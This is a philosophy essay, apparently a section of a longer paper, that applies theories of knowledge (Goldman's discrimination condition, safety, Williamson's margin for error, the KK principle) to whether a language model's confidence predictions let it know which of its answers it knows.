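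White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, examines the comparison behind this view. We treat other people as thermometers when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. White asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. If we should, it seems that when someone disagrees with us, we can't reasonably trust our own view over theirs unless we already had reason to think we were more likely to be right. White uses probability to suggest that the position may not be as bad as it looks.

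The base-rate predictor does what a calibrationist recommends to a thinker whose only evidence is its track record. It doesn't become more confident when an answer is fluent or seems obvious, since wrong answers can have these features too. This is an improvement on a model that is always certain, like the one Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness.

If a thermometer often fails in freezing weather, though, its average error rate is a poor guide to its reliability in that weather. Likewise, if a model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones and has accurate estimates of its success rate on each kind, then under calibrationism its confidence should be 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, like the two-level predictor's, rather than 0.7 on every question.

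Reliability can also depend on which answer is given. Jones's detector classifies 99.7% of widgets correctly, but its "defective" readings are right only about 25% of the time. If Jones set her confidence in each reading to the detector's overall reliability, she would be 99.7% confident in "defective" readings, which are usually wrong. She would be ignoring base rates, which Thomson mentions as one of the errors about probability that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied. To avoid this error, a calibrationist has to use the expected reliability of the particular answer, given how common each possible answer is.

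It is hard to say how much evidence about the particular case a calibrationist should use. If a model has correctly proved a theorem, the proof makes the theorem certain, and if the model took the proof fully into account, its error rate would make no difference. But the model may have good reason to suspect a mistake in the proof. The calibrationist wants the error rate to count, so the model has to set aside some of its reasoning when it estimates its reliability.

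Christensen discusses two principles from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz (2015), "Guess Calibration" and "Evidential Calibration". Their names suggest that the first applies expected reliability to whatever answer the thinker reached, and the second to the answer that the evidence supports. Under Guess Calibration, a thinker who misread the evidence may be as confident as one who read it correctly, provided their track records are equally good. Under Evidential Calibration, the thinker needs to know what the evidence supports, which is what they have reason to doubt. Sliwa and Horowitz endorse Evidential Calibration, but Christensen notes that Miriam Schoenfield has raised difficulties for it and for several other proposals.

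In a later paper, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield considers the approach of treating one's reasoning capacities exactly like any other instrument. She argues that this approach can't coherently explain why evidence of one's own unreliability should undermine one's conclusions when that evidence involves genuine uncertainty about what rationality requires.

A base-rate predictor avoids these difficulties because it doesn't evaluate the model's reasoning at all. It treats the model purely as an instrument, and anyone with the same record could make the same predictions. Those predictions are good information about the model, but they don't reflect any insight that the model has and others lack.

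### Knowledge of general competence

A calibrated base-rate predictor can know how good the model is at a given kind of question. If it has counted enough graded answers, its prediction of 0.7 matches the success rate because of evidence, not luck. With 10,000 answers, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. This knowledge is limited to questions like those in the record, and a change in the mix of easy and hard questions can make 0.7 wrong.

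The two-level predictor can give more specific information, because it has a success rate for each of two smaller groups of answers. But those rates don't show which answers in either group are wrong.

According to some reliabilists, knowing that one knows partly requires knowing that one's belief comes from a reliable process. A model with a 99% success rate can learn this from its record. It is also better placed than the lottery ticket holder in one respect, because its belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia comes from training, not from its success rate. The record adds only that what it has learned is usually correct. If the model then concludes that it knows the capital of Australia, it will be right in most such cases, but it would draw the same conclusion about the one answer in 100 that is wrong.

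People often have this kind of knowledge about themselves. A student who has taken many practice exams may know that she gets about 70% of the questions right without knowing which of her answers on a given exam are wrong. This can help her decide whether to take the real exam now or study for another month, but not which answers to check before she hands it in.

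## Whether knowing that one knows requires discrimination

A student who can't tell which of her exam answers are wrong lacks discrimination. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, makes discrimination a requirement for knowledge. He suggests that a person knows something if and only if they can distinguish its truth from the relevant alternatives. He points out that an old sense of "know", meaning to tell one thing from another, survives in phrases such as "He doesn't know right from left".

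### Barns, dogs and wolves

In Goldman's main example, Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they pass. He has excellent eyesight, takes his time looking at a barn in full view, and believes it is a barn. Most people would say he knows it. But suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché facsimiles that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't come across any yet, and this barn is real. Goldman thinks we would now be strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows, although his belief is still true and his evidence is the same. If a facsimile had stood there, Henry would have taken it for a barn.

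Not every possible mistake counts against knowledge. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. Goldman thinks Oscar still knows the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look quite different to him. An alternative counts against knowledge only if it would produce the same belief, falsely, through an experience that matches the actual one in every respect that helps cause the belief. Goldman calls such an alternative a perceptual equivalent. For Henry, a facsimile is a perceptual equivalent of a barn.

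Goldman limits his analysis to perceptual beliefs about physical objects, though he hopes it will lead to a general theory of knowledge. An argument about language models has to extend it to beliefs about one's own knowledge:

1. To know something, a thinker must be able to tell the actual situation from relevant alternatives in which it is false.
2. When a model believes "I know this answer", the relevant alternatives include questions it gets wrong but about which it would form that belief in the same way.
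3. A base-rate predictor responds to those questions exactly as it does to the ones the model gets right.

It follows that a model with only a base-rate predictor to go on doesn't know, of any particular answer, that it knows it.

A confidence of 0.7 is not yet the belief "I know this answer", so to apply the argument we assume that the model forms this belief whenever its confidence reaches some threshold. We also ignore lucky guesses, so that the model knows all 70 of its right answers. With the base-rate predictor and a threshold of 0.7, the model believes that it knows all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones, which are the facsimiles.

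Goldman applies the idea to a machine. He explains that people are tempted to say an electric-eye door "knows" someone is coming because it has a reliable mechanism for distinguishing something in front of it from nothing. Nobody would be tempted to say this about a door that stood open all day, even though it would let in the same people.

### Doubts about the barn case

Some philosophers think that Henry does know, because he is looking at a real barn and his perception of it is working normally. Ernest Sosa compares beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the thinker's competence. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". Henry's belief is apt, so he has animal knowledge despite the facsimiles. He lacks "reflective knowledge", which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is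 apt.

If Sosa is right, the first premise is false of some knowledge, but the conclusion about the base-rate predictor may still be true. Knowing that one knows requires competence at telling what one knows from what one doesn't. The base-rate predictor lacks this competence. Its belief "I know this answer" is true 70 times out of 100, but only because it is good at answering questions.

Other philosophers replace discrimination with other conditions. Robert Nozick required sensitivity, which the lottery ticket holder's belief lacked. In 1999, Sosa proposed safety instead. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, add that only false beliefs formed on the same basis count against safety. Someone who hears a reliable doorbell can therefore know that there is a visitor, even if a friend could easily have told them so when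 there was none.

Das and Salow also mention that relevantly similar false beliefs should count against a belief's safety, not just false beliefs in the same proposition. Otherwise any belief in a necessary truth would be safe, however carelessly the thinker formed it. Suppose a model firmly remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and couldn't easily have failed to know it. If only false beliefs in the same proposition count, the model's belief that it knows the capital is safe, even if it would claim to know every answer. If similar beliefs also count, the 30 wrong answers make that belief unsafe.

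When errors are very rare, a belief may be safe without being sensitive. Suppose the model gets only one answer in a million wrong and believes that it knows every answer. Like the ticket holder's belief, this one is never sensitive. But perhaps an error that rare could not easily have happened, in which case the belief is safe. Someone who requires only safety could therefore hold that a sufficiently accurate model knows that it knows, even if it can't discriminate between its right and wrong answers. The difficulty is that the ticket holder's belief would then be safe too, and most people deny that it is knowledge.

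### Which errors are relevant

Knowing that one knows can't require a high AUROC. Suppose a model names the capitals of 100 countries correctly and gives each answer a confidence of 0.99. Its AUROC is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. If a high AUROC were required, the model wouldn't count as knowing that it knows the capitals, only because it made no errors.

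Henry is in a similar position in an ordinary district, where his inability to spot facsimiles does no harm. But the model might also give 0.99 to wrong answers about medieval battles. Goldman raises the same problem when he asks whether Henry would know that he is seeing a barn if the only facsimiles were in Sweden. On one view, the thinker's circumstances alone settle which alternatives are relevant. On another, the choice also depends on what the person attributing the knowledge has in mind. Goldman is attracted to the second view but remains officially neutral.

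He does expect people to treat an alternative as more relevant if it is more likely, or more similar to the actual situation. By that standard, errors about battles matter much more for a model that answers any question its users ask than for one that a geography teacher uses only to check capitals.

AUROC also differs from Goldman's condition because it summarizes only the answers in a test, while his condition concerns what a thinker would believe in situations that may never arise. For example, a person might be able to tell a friend from her identical twin before meeting the twin. If a model gets only one of 100 questions wrong, the AUROC depends entirely on how its confidence in that answer ranks against its confidence in the others, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would be less confident in other wrong answers.

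The second premise counts only errors that would lead to the belief "I know this answer" in the same way. But a model's answers can come from very different processes. It may recall a capital from thousands of documents and guess the date of a battle. *On a flawed argument against the KK principle* (Okasha, 2013) helps to explain why the relevant process is the one that produces the model's belief about its own knowledge, not the one that produces the answer.

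Okasha criticizes a common argument that externalism refutes the KK principle. Externalists, who include reliabilists, hold that knowledge can depend on conditions to which the knower has no access. According to the argument, if knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, then people who know that they know something must know that their belief came from a reliable process, and they often don't know this. Okasha quotes six authors who reason this way, including one from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the principle.

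According to Okasha, the mistake is to substitute the definition of knowledge inside "knows that". A person can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O. In the same way, she can know that she knows something without knowing that she has a true belief from a reliable process. The definition can validly replace only the first "knows" in "she knows that she knows it". So to know that she knows it, she must believe that she knows it, a reliable process must have produced that belief, and she must in fact know it.

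To know that it knows something, a model therefore needs a reliable way of forming beliefs about what it knows, but it doesn't need to know its own track record. A model that always makes the same prediction forms these beliefs in the same way for every question, so all 30 errors count against the reliability of that method, however different the processes that produced the answers.

### Internal signals that the model doesn't report

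The third premise may be false for a model whose internal signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities did so in the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness.

Goldman describes a perceiver as a mechanism with two parts, one that turns stimulation into experiences and another that turns experiences into beliefs. Both have to discriminate for the perceiver to know something. In his example, Sam sees Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. Suppose the twins' eyebrows differ in shape and Sam's visual experience reflects the difference, but he has never learned which shape is Judy's. He would still take Trudy for Judy, so he doesn't know that he is looking at Judy. Similarly, token probabilities don't help a model know that it knows if they have no effect on its beliefs about its knowledge.

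A model's choices might reflect such signals even when its stated confidence doesn't. The interim research report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a test called the Delegate Game. A model could answer each question itself or leave it to a teammate whose performance on similar questions it had seen. The goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. The researchers had already tested the model on the questions, so they could calculate the correlation between its choice to answer and its earlier correctness.

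A correlation of 1 would mean that the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. On each of four sets of factual and reasoning questions, most of the models scored significantly above 0, but the highest score was 0.32. A model that answered when the two-level predictor gave 0.9 and delegated when it gave 0.5 would score 0.44. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

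A bad threshold for delegating could hide a model's real ability to tell when it is correct. On short factual questions, only two of 11 models raised the team's accuracy above chance level, partly because some delegated far too often and others too rarely. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness can overstate its insight, because the model may use surface features such as the length of the question. After the researchers controlled for some of these features, the choices of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, still followed their earlier correctness on all four sets.

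Another of Goldman's examples suggests that the origin of a signal matters. Sam can't tell the twins apart until he hits his head. Afterwards, without realizing it, he identifies someone as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole the same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that he knows it's Judy when he sees her, because he acquired the ability by accident. Goldman therefore requires that the tendency to form the belief have "an appropriate genesis", but admits that he can't say exactly what that involves.

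A model that delegates long questions, and happens to get long questions wrong, would be like Sam. If it had learned in training that it tends to fail on long questions, its ability would not be accidental, but it would still be judging the question rather than detecting whether it remembers the answer.

### Perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

The compressed predictor gives every right answer a confidence of 1.00 and every wrong answer 0.99, so it discriminates perfectly. Whether this helps the model know what it knows depends on the confidence threshold at which the model believes it knows an answer.

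| Predictor | Threshold | Answers the model believes it knows | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.70 | 100 | 30 |
| Two-level | 0.90 | 50 | 5 |
| Compressed | 0.95 | 100 | 30 |
| Compressed | 1.00 | 70 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the model forms the same belief at 0.99 as at 1.00, so the compressed predictor is no better than the base-rate predictor. Raising the threshold to 1.00 would prevent the belief for every wrong answer. Discrimination is therefore not enough unless the threshold separates the two scores.

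Calibration is one way to get the threshold right, because only one in 100 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.99 would be wrong. But it isn't necessary. A predictor that gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the model would have no false beliefs about what it knows.

The wrong answers would be like the wolves in Oscar's case, rather than like facsimiles, if completely different processes produced the 1.00s and the 0.99s and each led to the belief "I know this answer". On Goldman's analysis, the model could then know that it knows the 70 right answers while falsely believing that it knows the other 30. This sounds odd, but Oscar likewise knows that a dachshund is a dog, even though he would mistake a wolf for one.

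AUROC is also a poor guide to how many answers a model could know that it knows. Of the two earlier signals with an AUROC of 0.75, one marks 85 answers "high", and 15 of those are wrong, so the argument from the barn case applies to all 85. The other marks only 35 answers "high", but all of them are correct, so the model could know that it knows those 35, even though it can't tell its other correct answers from its wrong ones.

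### Errors inside a confidence group

The two-level predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 answers, five of which are wrong. Within that group, it gives every answer the base rate of 90%, so Goldman's argument applies again. The model can't distinguish the 45 right answers from the five wrong ones, so on a strict reading it doesn't know that it knows any of them.

A finer predictor can solve the problem for some answers. In the earlier example of grouping loss, if it separated the 40 safe questions from the 10 uncertain ones, the group of 40 would contain no errors. A group without relevant errors doesn't need to be divided further, so knowing that one knows doesn't require dividing the answers forever.

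Almost any large group of answers will contain a mistake, though. If one error in 1,000 were enough to rule out second-order knowledge for the whole group, people would have very little of it either. Goldman similarly argues that ordinary knowledge would be impossible if it required ruling out every logically possible alternative. Some errors must be rare enough to ignore, but his analysis gives no threshold.

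Sosa's example of the archer suggests a standard that allows for some error. When she hunts, she also has to choose which shots to take. She chooses well if she competently judges that a shot is worth the risk, given the distance, the wind and her own skill, though the shot may still miss. For Sosa, the best kind of success comes from shooting skill guided by this second-order competence.

Suppose the archer takes only shots with at least an 80% chance of hitting. If she judged her chances as the two-level predictor does, she would take 50 of 100 shots and hit 45 times. If she gave every shot a 0.7 chance, as the base-rate predictor does, she would never shoot. If all the targets were equally easy, however, taking every shot could be competent, and she would not need discrimination. By this standard, the model that names every capital correctly doesn't need it either.

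This standard gives the two-level predictor credit for choosing well, but choosing well may not be enough for knowing that one knows. The archer misses five of her 50 chosen shots, and when she takes those five she can't tell them from the other 45.

### Williamson's margin for error

Timothy Williamson's argument against the KK principle concerns thinkers whose ability to discriminate is limited. Das and Salow give a simplified version in which Mr Magoo judges the heights of randomly selected trees. If he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter.

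Suppose someone is looking at a tree 100 inches tall. They can know that it is at least 95 inches tall, but not that it is at least 98, because they could easily have believed that a 95-inch tree was at least 98 inches tall.

Now suppose he believes that he knows the tree is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have believed this about a tree of 98 inches. But the most he could have known about that tree is that it was at least 93 inches tall. His belief that he knows could therefore easily have been false, so it isn't knowledge. He knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall without being in a position to know that he knows it. By the same reasoning, the most he can know that he knows is that the tree is at least 90 inches tall, and each further level of knowledge lowers this minimum by another 5 inches.

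In *Taking a chance on KK*, Goodman and Salow (2017) explain why knowing that one knows something is harder than knowing it. A person knows something only if it is true in all nearby possibilities, and knows that they know it only if it is also true in all the possibilities near those. The requirement for knowing that one knows is stricter because a possibility near a nearby one need not itself be nearby.

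Williamson's conclusion extends beyond knowledge. *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* defines a condition as luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. Williamson argues that the only luminous conditions are trivial ones, which hold in every case or in none.

The argument can also apply to self-predictions. Suppose a model's memory of each answer has a strength between 0 and 100, the model knows the answer if the strength is at least 60, and it can assess that strength to within 5 points. At a strength of 62, it knows the answer but can't know that it knows, because a strength of 58 could have led to the same assessment. At 80, it can know both. Weak discrimination near the boundary leaves the model's first-order knowledge intact. The base-rate predictor is the extreme case, in which the margin covers the whole scale. A model that relies on it may know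 70 answers without knowing that it knows any of them.

Williamson's argument applies better to some kinds of knowledge than to others. Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that it fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. For example, the capital of Australia couldn't easily have been a different city. A model's self-predictions are more like estimates of a randomly selected tree's height. The tree could easily have been a different height, and the strength of a model's memory likewise varies from one question to the next.

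### Replies in defence of the KK principle

Some defenders of the principle deny that second-order knowledge needs a further margin for error. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, hold that reflective knowledge, unlike perceptual knowledge, doesn't require one. *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* argues that a margin for error describes what someone learns from a single inexact perception, so Magoo can use his knowledge of the margin only once after looking at the tree. These replies are more convincing for Magoo than for a language model whose assessment of its own memory is inexact, since that assessment would be a second source of error.

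Das and Salow instead ask how people find out that they know something. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book for writing postcards. They recall where each of their friends lives and conclude that they know all the addresses. They have answered a question about their own knowledge by thinking about their friends' addresses. Das and Salow describe this as using the rule "If p, believe that you know that p". A person who knows p follows the rule and always ends up with a true belief, but someone who only believes p is just trying to follow it and can end up with a false one.

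Magoo follows the rule when the tree is 100 inches tall, but only tries to when it is 98 inches tall. If his belief in the first case is based on following the rule, then his mistake in the second case has a different basis and doesn't make the first belief unsafe.

Das and Salow defend this way of describing the basis by comparing it with deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had, someone would have kept her from seeing the field and told her falsely that it contained a sheep, and she would have drawn the same conclusion, which would have been false. In the actual case, she still knows her conclusion. But if its basis were merely inference from something she believed, the false conclusion would have the same basis, and her actual conclusion would be unsafe. Das and Salow therefore take the basis to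 be inference from something she knew, and they treat the belief that one knows in the same way.

They acknowledge that a critic could reject the assumption that the two kinds of inference should be treated alike, and that without it they have given no positive reason to think beliefs formed by following the rule are always safe.

On their account, a model that believed "I know this" about every answer in the running example would follow the rule 70 times and merely try to follow it 30 times. Its 70 true beliefs would all be safe, even though it responds to the wrong answers in the same way. If safety is enough, the model would know that it knows 70 answers without any discrimination. Under Goldman's condition, it would not know this. The model seems to learn nothing about its own knowledge by applying the rule to every answer, which counts against treating safety in this sense as enough.

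*Could KK Be OK?* (Greco, 2014) defends the principle with a simple model of knowledge based on normal conditions. A thinker knows a claim if conditions are normal and the thinker is in a state that, in normal conditions, occurs only when the claim is true. In normal conditions, that state also occurs only when the thinker knows the claim, so the thinker knows that they know it. Greco combines this model with contextualism, the view that the standards for "know" vary with context, and argues that the principle holds within each context but can fail across contexts.

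One objection is that this makes knowledge too easy if "normal" describes a person's conditions as a whole. Someone who knows that she has hands would then be in normal conditions, so she could also learn the time from a stopped clock that happened to be right. A defender could instead require normal conditions for each belief. But then conditions might be normal for knowing something and not for knowing that one knows it, and the argument for the KK principle would no longer work.

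Goodman and Salow develop a related account partly in response to a different argument against the principle. Someone will flip up to 1,000 fair coins in order, stopping when one lands heads. Suppose the first coin will in fact land heads. You can surely know in advance that the last coin won't be flipped, so there must be a first coin that you know won't be flipped, say the 21st. You don't know whether the 20th will be flipped, but you know that it won't land tails, because if it did, the 21st would be flipped.

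Plausibly, if a fair coin will be flipped, you don't know that it won't land tails. By the KK principle, you can know that you know the 20th coin won't land tails. You could then conclude that the 20th coin won't be flipped, which contradicts the assumption that the 21st is the first coin you know won't be flipped. Goodman and Salow conclude that defenders of the KK principle must accept that people can know something that has a substantial chance of being false.

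To make this more plausible, Goodman and Salow order situations by how normal they are. A person knows whatever is true in all the relevant situations that fit their evidence. A situation is relevant if it is at least as normal as the actual one, or if no other situation that fits the evidence is far more normal. You can then know in advance that the 20th coin won't land tails, but you would lose this knowledge if you saw the first 19 land tails. The KK principle holds because being at least as normal, unlike being nearby, is transitive. If one situation is at least as normal as a second, and the second is at least as normal as a third, then the first is at least as normal as the third. But Goodman and Salow point out that the same framework can also represent a margin for error, in which case the principle fails.

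If knowledge depends on normality, a model could know that it knows an answer without discrimination only if its errors are abnormal. Errors are hardly abnormal for a model that gets 30 of 100 ordinary questions wrong. They might be for a model that gets one answer in a million wrong, but by the same reasoning, someone holding a lottery ticket might know that it will lose.
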